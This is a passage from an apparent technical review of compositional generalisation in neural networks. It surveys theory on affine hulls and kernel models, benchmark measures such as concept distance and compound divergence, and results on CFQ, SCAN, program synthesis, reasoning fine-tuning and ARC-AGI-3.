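Mahajan and colleagues represent each combination as a row with a one for each attribute value it has and zeros elsewhere. The discrete affine hull of the training set contains every combination whose row is a weighted sum of training rows, where the weights add up to one and may be negative. A model of this form that matches the true image distribution for every training combination also matches it for every combination in the hull. The proof applies the same weights to the learned energies. For two attributes, they also prove that a model can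 fit every training combination perfectly and still be wrong outside the hull.

With two attributes, the hull is simple to describe. Linking training combinations that share a value divides the training set into connected groups. Each group determines every pairing of its own colours and shapes, and no others. This confirms that the two blocks in the grid need to be connected.

With three or more attributes, a chain of training combinations that each differ from the next in one value is still enough if it covers every value, but it is not necessary. In the set 000, 100, 001 and 111, no such chain connects 111 to the other three, because it differs from each of them in at least two values, yet the set's hull contains all eight combinations. A held-out combination is outside the hull if adding its row to the matrix of training rows raises the matrix's rank, so a researcher can check any training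 set before training a network.

For *m* attributes with *d* values each, the minimum number of training combinations required is 1 + *m*(*d* − 1). Ten attributes with ten values each make ten billion combinations, of which only 91 are required. If the researcher picks the combinations at random, a bound by Mahajan and colleagues implies that about 5,300 are enough with a probability of at least 95%. A random split therefore nearly always tests combinations that the training data determine.

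Ordinary classifiers don't use this information. One that predicts whole combinations learns to give a missing combination a probability of zero, because it never occurs in training. Compositional risk minimisation instead trains a classifier with one energy per value, then uses the training images to calculate a correction for each missing combination.

Mahajan and colleagues tested the method on several datasets, including Waterbirds, which contains images of waterbirds and landbirds against water or land. For the three datasets below, they left each of the four combinations out of the training data in turn. The scores are each classifier's accuracy on the combination where it was least accurate.

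| Dataset | Ordinary training | Energies without the correction | Full method | Full method, no combination missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 43.0% | 55.7% | 78.7% | 86.0% |
| CelebA | 39.0% | 58.9% | 81.8% | 89.0% |
| MetaShift | 60.5% | 58.7% | 73.4% | 74.7% |

Under the model, the three remaining combinations always determine the fourth, so the ordinary classifiers failed on data that should have been sufficient. The full method did much better but did not fully close the gap, perhaps because real photographs only roughly fit the assumed form. On CelebA with five attributes instead of two, its lead over the next best method grew from 14 to about 29 points.

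Wiedemer and colleagues prove a similar result by assuming, instead of energies, that a known rule assembles each image from separate parts, such as one figure drawn over another. Covering every attribute value is not enough in this case, because every pixel of the rear figure must also be visible in at least one training image. If the two figures always appear in nearly the same place, the front one hides part of the rear one, and more such images won't reveal it. What a network can infer therefore depends on both the training combinations and how the attributes produce the image.

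A generator may not even need the attribute values in advance. *Nonlinear Representation Learning in Deep Generative Models for Out-of-distribution Generation* considers *d* hidden factors and training datasets that each shift one factor. The number of datasets grows only in proportion to *d*. The paper proves that a network that fits these datasets closely enough can also generate exponentially many unseen combinations of the shifts, however far they are from the training data. The theorem assumes that training finds a nearly optimal fit, which ordinary training may not do.

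### Must a network's codes be linear?

These results show that additive structure is sufficient. Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2026), in *Compositional Generalization Requires Linear, Orthogonal Representations in Vision Embedding Models*, argue that it is also necessary. They consider a fixed network that turns images into codes and a linear classifier trained on those codes, and they set three requirements:

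- Every combination must have some possible code that the classifier would read correctly.
- A classifier trained on any permitted training set must get every combination right.
- Classifiers trained on different permitted sets must give the same probabilities for every image.

The theorem covers attributes with two values. It permits either every training set with one more than half of the combinations, or every set made up of one combination and those that differ from it in exactly one attribute, such as 000, 100, 010 and 001. Under these requirements, the codes must be linearly factored, and changing one attribute must move the code at right angles to the movement from changing any other.

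The proof relies on gradient descent, the usual training method, which tends towards the boundary that leaves the widest margin between two classes. If training on any permitted set has to give the same answers, changing an image's colour must move it parallel to the boundary between shapes.

A non-additive code can support recombination from one permitted training set but not from another, so it matters whether success is required for every permitted set. Suppose the code is (0,0) for a red circle, (1,0) for a red triangle, (0,1) for a blue circle and (2,2) for a blue triangle. An additive code would put the blue triangle at (1,1). A widest-margin classifier trained for shape on the first three combinations places its boundary at *x* = 0.5 and classifies the blue triangle correctly. If the blue triangle replaces the red one in training, the boundary becomes 2*x* + *y* = 3.5, and the classifier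 labels the red triangle a circle.

A network trained once on one dataset can therefore recombine attributes without fully additive codes. The paper calls the requirement of identical probabilities an idealisation and acknowledges that, in practice, researchers train the encoder only once. The theorem is best read as a condition for complete reliability across training sets, not for success on one test.

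Their measurements of pre-trained image encoders, including CLIP, SigLIP and DINO, fit this interpretation. Sums of value vectors explained 40% to 60% of the relevant variation in the codes, compared with 12% to 42% for a random baseline. Directions for different attributes had an average cosine similarity of 0.09 to 0.12, where 0 means perpendicular, compared with 0.32 in an untrained network. Encoders with more additive codes also did better on unseen combinations, but this is a correlation, and better training could have improved both.

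### Similarity with negative weights

Lippl and Stachenfeld (2025), in *When Does Compositional Structure Yield Compositional Generalization?*, examined what simple learners do with codes that already represent the attributes well. They studied kernel models, which predict an output by comparing the input with every training example:

*f*(*x*) = *w*₁ × similarity(*x*, *t*₁) + *w*₂ × similarity(*x*, *t*₂) + …

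Training sets the weights *w* but leaves the internal codes fixed, so the similarities stay fixed too. Very wide neural networks behave approximately like this. Lippl and Stachenfeld assume that the similarity of two inputs depends only on how many attribute values they share. For a given number of attributes, this is equivalent to assuming that similarity depends only on concept distance.

They prove that such a model can only add up terms for conjunctions it saw in training. A conjunction is one attribute value or several together, such as "small" or "small and red". On the training set 000, 100, 010 and 001, the output for the small red triangle can include terms for "triangle and red", "small and red" and each single value. The output for the small blue triangle can include only terms for "triangle", "small" and "blue", since no two of these occur together in training. In general, a combination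 of *I* attributes at distance *D* shares a conjunction of at most *I* − *D* values with any training example.

This rules out some tasks. Suppose a network learns which pairs of items belong to the same group and must then judge new pairs. Items A and B are in one group, and D and E are in another. With two inputs, the output for a new pair is *f*₁(first item) + *f*₂(second item). The outputs for (A, B) and (D, E) should be positive, and those for (A, E) and (D, B) negative. But the first two outputs have the same sum as the last two, *f*₁(A) + *f*₁(D) + *f*₂(B) + *f*₂(E), so no such model can get all four right.

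Reading or drawing separate attributes is possible. On the cube, suppose similarity is the number of shared values and the target output is +1 for small and −1 for large. Training on 000, 100, 010 and 001 then gives a weight of +1 to the small red circle (000), −1 to the large red circle (100) and 0 to the other two. The small blue triangle, at distance 2, shares one value with the small red circle and none with the large one, so the output is correctly 1 − 0 = 1. The two red circles differ only in size, so subtracting one similarity from the other isolates size.

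The majority vote failed at distance 2 because it could only add support from its neighbours. A model that can also subtract similarities gives the compositional answer, even though it is still similarity-based. Accuracy that stays high as distance increases is therefore evidence against copying and voting, but not against every mechanism that compares new inputs with old ones.

### Memorisation and shortcuts

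The theory also predicts two kinds of failure on tasks that a kernel model could solve in principle. One is memorisation leak, which happens when the codes represent whole combinations as well as single values. The model then uses both to fit the training data, and the part of the answer it stores for whole combinations doesn't transfer to new ones.

Lippl and Stachenfeld calculate the effect for adding two numbers, each represented as an unordered symbol. Let *S* measure how strongly the code represents each number separately, where ½ means that it stores nothing jointly. Training includes every pair that contains at least one of *p* chosen numbers. If the chosen numbers average zero, and so do all the numbers, the model multiplies the correct answer for unseen pairs by

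*m* = *pS* / (1 + (*p* − 2)*S*)

For *S* = 0.4, this is 0.67 when *p* = 1, 0.80 when *p* = 2 and 0.89 when *p* = 4. After training only on pairs that contain zero, the model would answer 3 + 4 with about 4.7. More varied training pairs reduce the error, but a deeper network can increase it. In the limit of infinite depth, the codes of a standard random network represent only whole combinations, so the model becomes a look-up table.

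The other failure is shortcut bias. In one task, a context signal determines which of two features gives the answer. The hardest split leaves a quarter of the feature combinations out of training, so context alone correctly predicts two thirds of the training answers. Many kernel models learned this shortcut, memorised the exceptions and got every test item wrong. When the gaps in the training data were smaller, the shortcut was less useful and most models generalised correctly.

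Lippl and Stachenfeld found both failures in networks whose internal representations could change during training. Convolutional networks, ResNets and vision transformers learned to add numbers shown as pairs of handwritten digits or photographs. Their answers for unseen pairs were too close to zero but still roughly proportional to the correct sums. Larger training sets reduced this shrinkage. Placing the two pictures farther apart also reduced it, which fits the earlier finding that networks recombine things more easily when those things don't overlap. On the hardest context split, all three kinds of network did worse than chance. The theory predicts the direction of these effects in such networks but not their size.

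### The adversarial set again

The adversarial training set from the work of Okawa and colleagues, 000, 100, 001 and 111, provides a hard test of these accounts. Their image generator drew small triangles when they asked for small circles. The small red circle, 010, is at distance 1 from the training data, and the other combinations determine its code:

code(010) = code(111) − code(100) − code(001) + 2 × code(000)

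Digit by digit, the small circle 010 equals 111 − 100 − 001 + 2 × 000. The weights add up to one, so 010 is in the affine hull of the training combinations. The other small circle, 011, is also in the hull because it equals 111 − 100 + 000. The training data therefore contained enough information for the generator to draw both, if the attributes combine additively.

Addition explains why 010 might be harder than its distance suggests. Its sum has an error variance of 7, the same as for the small blue triangle at distance 2 in the standard set. But the variance for 011 is only 3, the same as for 110, the small red triangle. The generator failed on 011 but drew small triangles without trouble, so error variance can't be the full explanation.

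The adversarial set is also harder for the kernel model. No two combinations in the set differ only in size, so the model has to isolate size by adding and subtracting similarities to all four combinations. Memorisation easily upsets this balance. The table shows the model's output for size when similarity is the number of shared values plus a bonus for identical combinations. All three objects are small, so the output should be positive.

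| Extra similarity | 110, standard set (distance 1) | 111, standard set (distance 2) | 010, adversarial set (distance 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.5 | 0.51 | 0.34 | 0.09 |
| 1 | 0.33 | 0.17 | −0.10 |
| 6 | 0.02 | −0.03 | −0.20 |

With no memorisation, the model is right every time. As memorisation increases, it fails first on the adversarial combination at distance 1, then on the standard one at distance 2. Distance predicts the order of failure within the standard set, but not across the standard and adversarial sets.

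However, the kernel model predicts a different failure from the one observed. At an extra similarity of 1, it gets only the size of 010 wrong, drawing a large red circle instead of a small one, and it gets 011, the other small circle, completely right. The real generator got the size right and the shape wrong on both. When Okawa and colleagues swapped circles and triangles in the adversarial set, the failure disappeared, and the same swap made the standard set fail. A model that only counts shared values gives equivalent predictions before and after the swap, so something about drawing small circles and triangles must matter that neither account includes.

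| Training set | Held-out combination | Distance | Do additive codes determine it? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 000, 100, 010, 001 | 111 | 2 | yes | the generator learned it |
| 000, 100, 001, 111 | 010 | 1 | yes | the generator drew triangles |
| (1,1), (2,2) | (1,2) | 1 | no | any code fits the training data |

How far a combination is from the training data, whether it can be inferred from that data, and which rule the network learns are therefore separate questions. A researcher can count the distance and check the affine hull before training, but has to test the trained network to see which of the many rules that fit the data it has learned.

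## Graded tests for text, programs and large pre-trained models

Concept distance works only if every item has the same list of attributes, but questions and computer programs don't. One question may have a single verb and another four, with some clauses nested inside others. Researchers therefore need a different definition of distance to grade tests on such data.

### Compound divergence

Keysers, Schärli and colleagues (2019), in *Measuring Compositional Generalization*, compared how often parts ("atoms") and combinations of parts ("compounds") occur in the training and test sets. In one of their examples, the training questions are "Who directed Inception?" and "Did Christopher Nolan produce Goldfinger?", and the test questions are "Did Christopher Nolan direct Goldfinger?" and "Who produced Inception?" Both sets contain the same atoms, which are the verbs, names and question patterns,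 but compounds such as "who directed" occur in only one set.

If compound *k* makes up a share *p*_k of the compounds in training and *q*_k of those in the test set, the similarity of the two sets is

*C* = *p*₁^α × *q*₁^(1−α) + *p*₂^α × *q*₂^(1−α) + …

*C* is 1 if each compound has the same share in both sets and 0 if the sets have no compound in common. Compound divergence is 1 − *C* with α = 0.1. Atom divergence applies the same formula to atoms, with α = 0.5. Keysers and colleagues give less weight to a compound that nearly always occurs inside the same larger compound.

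Because α is low for compounds, the divergence depends more on whether a compound occurs in training than on how often. Suppose four compounds each make up a quarter of the test set, and training contains only three of them, in equal shares. The divergence is 0.23, but it falls to 0.05 if the fourth compound makes up 1% of the training set. With α = 0.5, the same change would lower it only from 0.13 to 0.09.

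Keysers and colleagues recommend maximizing compound divergence while keeping atom divergence at or below 0.02. Otherwise, a network might fail because the parts were rare in training rather than because the combinations were new. Several of the image tests exceed this limit. In the 64-combination grid with *c* = 1, each high value makes up 12.5% of the training values for its attribute but 37.5% of the test values, which gives an atom divergence of 0.13. The four-combination training set used by Okawa and colleagues has the same atom divergence. The (*n*, *k*) grid has an atom divergence of zero because each value is as common in training as in testing.

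Like the similarity index, compound divergence describes a whole split, so plotting accuracy against it requires making many splits and training a new network on each. Keysers and colleagues used an algorithm that starts with empty training and test sets and adds examples to them in turn, each time picking one that keeps both divergences close to their targets. It occasionally removes examples so that an early choice doesn't lead to a poor final split.

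### CFQ scores, then and now

Keysers and colleagues applied the method to Compositional Freebase Questions (CFQ), their dataset of 239,357 English questions. For each question, a network has to write a query in SPARQL, a language for looking up facts in a database. A program generated the questions from 443 rules. These rules are the atoms, and the compounds are the ways the rules combine in a question.

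Three kinds of network were trained on about 96,000 of the questions and on SCAN, a dataset of commands such as "jump twice". One of them, the LSTM, is an older design that reads a sentence one word at a time.

| Dataset and split | LSTM | Transformer | Universal Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| CFQ, random | 97.4% | 98.5% | 98.0% |
| CFQ, maximum compound divergence | 14.9% | 17.9% | 18.9% |
| SCAN, random | 99.9% | 100.0% | 99.9% |
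| SCAN, maximum compound divergence | 6.1% | 1.1% | 1.2% |

They also made splits at steps of 0.1 between these extremes, and accuracy fell as compound divergence rose. Across the CFQ splits, compound divergence accounted for 81% to 88% of the variation in accuracy, while differences in length between training and test examples accounted for 11% to 22%.

Holding data out by a rule sometimes left the test set close to the training set, as with the crystals in the study by Yu and colleagues. In one CFQ split, the training and test sets shared no query patterns, but the compound divergence between them was only 0.008.

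Splits with nearly the same divergence can differ in difficulty. The three maximum-divergence splits of CFQ have divergences between 0.69 and 0.71. The networks scored 29% to 37% on one of them, which, given the averages in the table, means they averaged at most about 14% on the other two.

Later methods have surpassed these scores. *Compositional Semantic Parsing with Large Language Models* (2022) reports an average of 95.0% on the same three splits with about 1% of the training data. Its method has a large language model break each question into simpler subproblems and solve them using worked examples. Wizwand, a site that collects benchmark scores, still lists this method first on two of the splits, with 95.3% and 95.5%, and Grounded Graph Decoding first on the third, with 98.6%. *CompoST* (2025), a newer question-answering benchmark, cites the early CFQ results as evidence of a consistent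 difficulty across architectures, but that difficulty had largely disappeared on CFQ by 2022.

CFQ remains a useful model for designing tests. *Reflective Compositional Grounding for Natural-Language-to-SPARQL* (2026) treats it as a standard for controlled splits but explains that it leaves out two difficulties of open databases. The relation a question asks about may have an unfamiliar name, or the query may have to follow a path through several relations.

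### Distance between programs

In program synthesis, a network sees example inputs and outputs and has to write a program that turns each input into its output. In *Beyond the Training Distribution*, Voigt, Habeck and Giesen (2026) generated about seven million arithmetic programs with one input, *x*, and up to six operations, such as addition, sine and square root. They trained small transformers on a million of these programs, with 1,000 input-output pairs for each. An answer counted as correct if its output matched on every pair, even if the code was different.

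Voigt and colleagues measured distance in two ways. For syntactic distance, which compares structure, they broke each program's tree of operations into small overlapping pieces and condensed the counts of these pieces into 32 numbers. For semantic distance, which compares behaviour, they ran each program on a fixed series of inputs, rescaled the outputs so that only the shape of the curve mattered, and condensed the results into 32 numbers. The programs *x* and *x* + *x* are therefore at semantic distance zero, although neither is a correct answer when the other is required.

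To test extrapolation, they found the centre of all the programs under each measure and drew a boundary around the 80% closest to it. They trained the networks on programs inside the boundary and tested them on new programs from inside and outside it.

| Distance measure | Attempts allowed | Inside the boundary | Outside the boundary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic | 1 | 13.1% | 13.1% |
| Semantic | 10 | 35.9% | 36.6% |
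| Syntactic | 1 | 18.8% | 13.0% |
| Syntactic | 10 | 41.6% | 30.5% |

The networks produced familiar and unfamiliar behaviour equally well, but they lost about 30% of their first-attempt accuracy on programs with unfamiliar syntactic structures. Larger networks did better on both familiar and unfamiliar structures, but the gap between the two grew.

The boundary is a rough way to grade distance, since a program just outside it may be very close to a training program. Unusual structures may also be harder to write, even for a network that has trained on them. Testing a network trained on programs from both sides of the boundary would show how much of the drop comes from this difficulty.

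Voigt and colleagues also measured the distance from each test program to the nearest training program. When the training and test programs came from different distributions, the programs the networks solved were on average closer to the training set than those they failed. The researchers call this success "fuzzy behavioral retrieval", meaning interpolation between behaviours. But when they chose programs to vary in both structure and behaviour, all the test programs were close to the training set, and solved and failed programs were about equally close. The networks still failed on about 80% of first attempts, so being near a training program was not enough for success.

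That varied training set also gave the most stable results, with about 19% correct on all three kinds of test set. A network trained on programs chosen only for varied behaviour scored 30.5% on similar programs but about 10% on the other two kinds of test set.

### Time series

Lan and colleagues tested ten generators of time series, measuring how far each attribute combination was from the training data by its average Hamming distance to the nearest training items. They scored each generated series by whether another network could pick out its description from a set of alternatives. This scoring network might also do worse on unfamiliar combinations, so they divided each generator's score by the score for real series with the same descriptions.

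Most of the generators did worse on the farthest fifth of the test items than on the closest fifth. The stronger generators lost more accuracy but still scored higher on the farthest items than the weaker generators did on the closest ones. Ranking the generators only by the size of the drop would therefore have favoured the weaker ones.

TimeVQVAE, a generator with little or no drop, had low accuracy throughout. Lan and colleagues attribute its apparent robustness to its responding only weakly to the requested attributes. It also receives a single label for each complete combination, so its input doesn't show which attributes two combinations share. Its small drop isn't evidence of recombination, and neither is the copier's flat exact-match curve.

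### Reasoning problems

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking RL Evaluation*, graded problems by meaning. They collected 44,785 problems from four benchmarks and used a separate network to turn each into a vector, with similar meanings close together. They then clustered the vectors and used the 2,000 problems nearest the centre of one cluster as the training set.

They fine-tuned two versions of the language model Qwen2.5, with 3 billion and 7 billion parameters, using reinforcement learning that rewarded correct final answers. They tested the models on five groups of 80 other problems at increasing distance from the same centre. The table gives each fine-tuned model's accuracy minus that of the original model, in percentage points.

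| Model | Closest | Second | Third | Fourth | Farthest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion parameters | +2.25 | +1.25 | 0.00 | −1.00 | −3.75 |
| 7 billion parameters | +7.25 | +6.50 | +5.00 | +1.25 | −2.50 |

Subtracting the original model's score helps correct for some groups being harder than others. Chen and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning on a narrow set of problems can make a model worse at others. The evidence for this is thin, because a loss of 2.5 points on 80 problems is only two problems. The evidence for a downward trend is stronger, because both models' gains shrink at every step, and five numbers in random order would be descending only once in 120 times.

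But distance in meaning can differ from distance in composition. Two problems about trains can require different mathematics, and a problem about trains can lead to the same equation as one about apples. The four benchmarks include both mathematics and healthcare questions, so the farthest problems may differ mainly in subject. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that using a different network to compare meanings could produce different groups.

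They also found that a benchmark's standard test set can be a very weak test. On MATH, a collection of mathematics problems, the larger model scored 74.0% after reinforcement learning, whether it trained on the training problems or the test problems. This may be partly because models memorise little during reinforcement learning. When trained instead to imitate written answers, the model scored 42.0% using worked solutions to the training problems and 64.2% using the test problems.

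### Correct parts, wrong whole

Lake and Baroni later proposed meta-learning for compositionality, in which a network practises on many small invented grammars. In each one, some made-up words stand for colours and others repeat or rearrange the colours around them. The network sees 14 examples and must translate new phrases with its weights fixed. In *Recombination without composition leads to systematic limits of meta-learned neural networks*, Willkomm, Woydt and colleagues (2026) trained a transformer this way, and it translated 95.2% of new phrases correctly.

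However, 178 of the 200 test grammars used a set of rule forms that had also occurred together in training, so Willkomm and colleagues made harder tests. When they paired familiar parts of rules in new ways, the transformer scored 95%, compared with 96% for familiar pairings. Accuracy fell to between 13% and 45% when they changed a property that had been fixed throughout training, such as the position of the function word. In the terms used for images, the new pairings are unseen combinations and the new positions are unseen values, so the low scores provide little evidence about recombination.

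Another test used only familiar kinds of rule and familiar lengths. The function *f* reverses the order of its two arguments, and *g* keeps it. The examples demonstrated both functions and both ways of combining two of them. The transformer reproduced every example and then had to apply three functions in a row.

| Query | Correct |
|---|---|
| *fff* | 100% |
| *fgf*, inner and outer parts asked separately | 98.8% (both parts right) |
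| *fgf*, asked as a whole | 0% |
| *gfg*, inner and outer parts asked separately | 100% (both parts right) |
| *gfg*, asked as a whole | 2.6% |

In 80.5% of cases, the transformer answered *fgf* with the correct answer to *fff*, a query it always got right. The two queries differ in only one function, so a count of differences would place them right next to each other. The transformer could substitute new words and rule parts into a familiar structure, but it could not reliably use the result of one step in the next.

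These networks were small and trained only on the invented grammars. Willkomm and colleagues suspect that larger models have similar weaknesses but did not test any. They also leave open whether broader training would remove the failure.

*Transformers Can Learn Rules They've Never Seen* (2026) reports contrary evidence from transformers trained on chains of operations on binary numbers, with one pair of operations withheld at a time, such as XOR followed by OR. On the 49 withheld pairs, the transformers averaged 41.8%, compared with 4.3% for kernel ridge regression, a similarity-based method of the type that Lippl and Stachenfeld analysed. A nearest-neighbour method scored zero on every pair. The transformers beat both baselines on all 49 pairs, which is hard to explain by simple copying.

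Each test withheld a single pair of operations, but accuracy on the withheld pair varied widely. It was 73.2% for XOR followed by OR and 28.2% for a right shift followed by XOR. A right shift discards the last digit, so different inputs can give the same output. *Transformers Can Learn Rules They've Never Seen* attributes the lower score to this loss of information, which lets a network fit the training chains without learning the withheld operation exactly.

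### Benchmarks that disagree

If these tests measured the same ability, they should rank networks in roughly the same order. In *The Validity of Evaluation Results*, Sun, Williams and Hupkes (2023) compared the rankings of six kinds of model on 18 splits of four text datasets, using Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical rankings, 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for opposite ones.

The average τ between different splits was 0.22, which means that two splits rank two models in the same order about 61% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Only 10 of the 153 pairs of splits had a τ above 0.7. Some of the disagreement is noise, because even the same split gave an average τ of only 0.76 between training runs with different seeds. Many models also scored close to zero on the SCAN splits, so tiny differences determined their order.

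Other differences are too large to be noise. The pre-trained models T5 and BART scored 82.9% and 78.6% on the generalisation test of COGS, a dataset for translating sentences into logical formulas. On the SCAN split that tests new uses of "jump", T5 scored 95.0% and BART 0.4%.

Sun and colleagues found that the source of the data affected the rankings more than the splitting method did. Rankings from human-written datasets agreed fairly well with each other, with an average τ of 0.54, but the average between human-written and computer-generated datasets was only 0.19. Two datasets can therefore give different results even with the same definition of distance. Within SCAN alone, T5 scored 24.6%, 34.1% and 11.1% on three splits with almost identical compound divergence.

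### When the simpler test is harder

The number of steps in a problem, which researchers often use to measure difficulty, can rank problems in the wrong order. In *Farther the Shift, Sparser the Representation*, Jin, Yin and colleagues (2026) trained transformers on facts about an invented network of entities. The facts followed rules such as "if P1 links *x* to *y* and P2 links *y* to *z*, then P3 links *x* to *z*". They then tested the transformers on facts that were missing from training but followed from the rules. The largest transformer got 63% right when the shortest supporting rule had three or more steps, but only 38% when it had one or two.

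Jin and colleagues explain that short rules are easier to satisfy, so a question often has several valid answers. If three answers are valid and the scoring accepts only one, a perfect reasoner would score 33%, so the score partly measures ambiguity. The paper also describes the longer-rule test as in-distribution in its main text and out-of-distribution in its appendix, so these labels can't be used to judge distance from the training data.

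*Panini* (2026), a study of grammars for robot designs, found lower error on held-out types of operation sequence than on familiar ones. The sequences differed in length, but even among those with four operations, the error was 0.0118 on held-out types and 0.1705 on familiar ones. Rotation, the hardest operation to predict, occurred only in the familiar types. Both groups would need to include the same operations to separate the effect of new combinations from that of hard operations.

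### When the training data are unknown

All these measures require access to the training data. As Voigt and colleagues point out, the developers of leading language models rarely disclose theirs, so outsiders can't calculate how far a test problem is from the nearest training example. Even if the data were published, someone would still have to search trillions of words for near matches, including paraphrases and translations, and decide which properties count as attributes.

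Suppose a researcher fine-tunes a model on a known dataset *T* after its developer pre-trained it on unknown data *P*. A test item's distance to all the training data is the smaller of its distances to *T* and *P*. The researcher can calculate only the distance to *T*, which is an upper limit on the distance to all the training data. An item at distance 4 from *T* may be at distance 1 from *P*, or may even occur in *P*. High accuracy on items far from *T* could therefore come from recombination or from having seen the same or similar items in pre-training. The CFQ result from 2022 has this problem, because compound divergence compares the test questions only with CFQ's own training set.

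Researchers have three main ways around the problem. One is to invent a new task and train a network on it from scratch, as Voigt and colleagues did with programs and Shintani did with arithmetic. This lets researchers know every training example, but a small network trained on one task may behave differently from a large pre-trained model.

New tasks for pre-trained models are harder to interpret. The results of Willkomm and colleagues show that a network can do well on new words by fitting them into familiar structures, so inventing a vocabulary does not by itself make a task distant from the training data. Chen and colleagues instead changed a rule in existing mathematics problems, such as the order of arithmetic operations. The larger model scored 41.2% on these problems and 74.8% on ordinary ones. In one example, it applied the standard rule instead of the new one. But the drop can't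 be matched to a particular distance from the training data, and suppressing a familiar rule may be difficult in itself.

Another option is to fine-tune the model on a controlled subset, as in the test with five groups of problems. This measures how far the benefit of the fine-tuning spreads, but not how far the model's existing abilities extend beyond its pre-training data.

If the training data are public, researchers can also count how often two concepts occur together, as Uselis and colleagues did for adjectives and nouns in LAION-400M. Willkomm and colleagues cite studies in which language models were more accurate on material that was more common in pre-training. But word counts are an imperfect record of what a model trained on. A caption may call a red apple just "apple", and a caption with both "red" and "apple" may describe an apple on a red table. A count of zero therefore does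 not prove that a combination is new. Pairs also allow only a concept distance of 1, so grading by distance would require counting larger combinations, most of which are rare. The results may not apply to the leading models, whose training data remain private.

### ARC-AGI-3

Some benchmarks try to avoid the problem by using tasks unlikely to resemble anything in a model's training data. ARC-AGI-3 consists of interactive puzzles whose rules the player has to discover. People could solve all the puzzles when the ARC Prize Foundation introduced the benchmark in *ARC-AGI-3* (March 2026).

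A model's score on such a benchmark doesn't show how accuracy changes with distance, because nobody has measured how far each puzzle is from the model's training data. If a model solved 70% of the puzzles, its failures could be concentrated among the most distant ones or spread evenly. A score of 100% would mean that accuracy was the same at every distance in the test, but those distances could all be small. Once a benchmark is public, developers may also train their models on similar puzzles, which would reduce the distances even though the test stayed the same.
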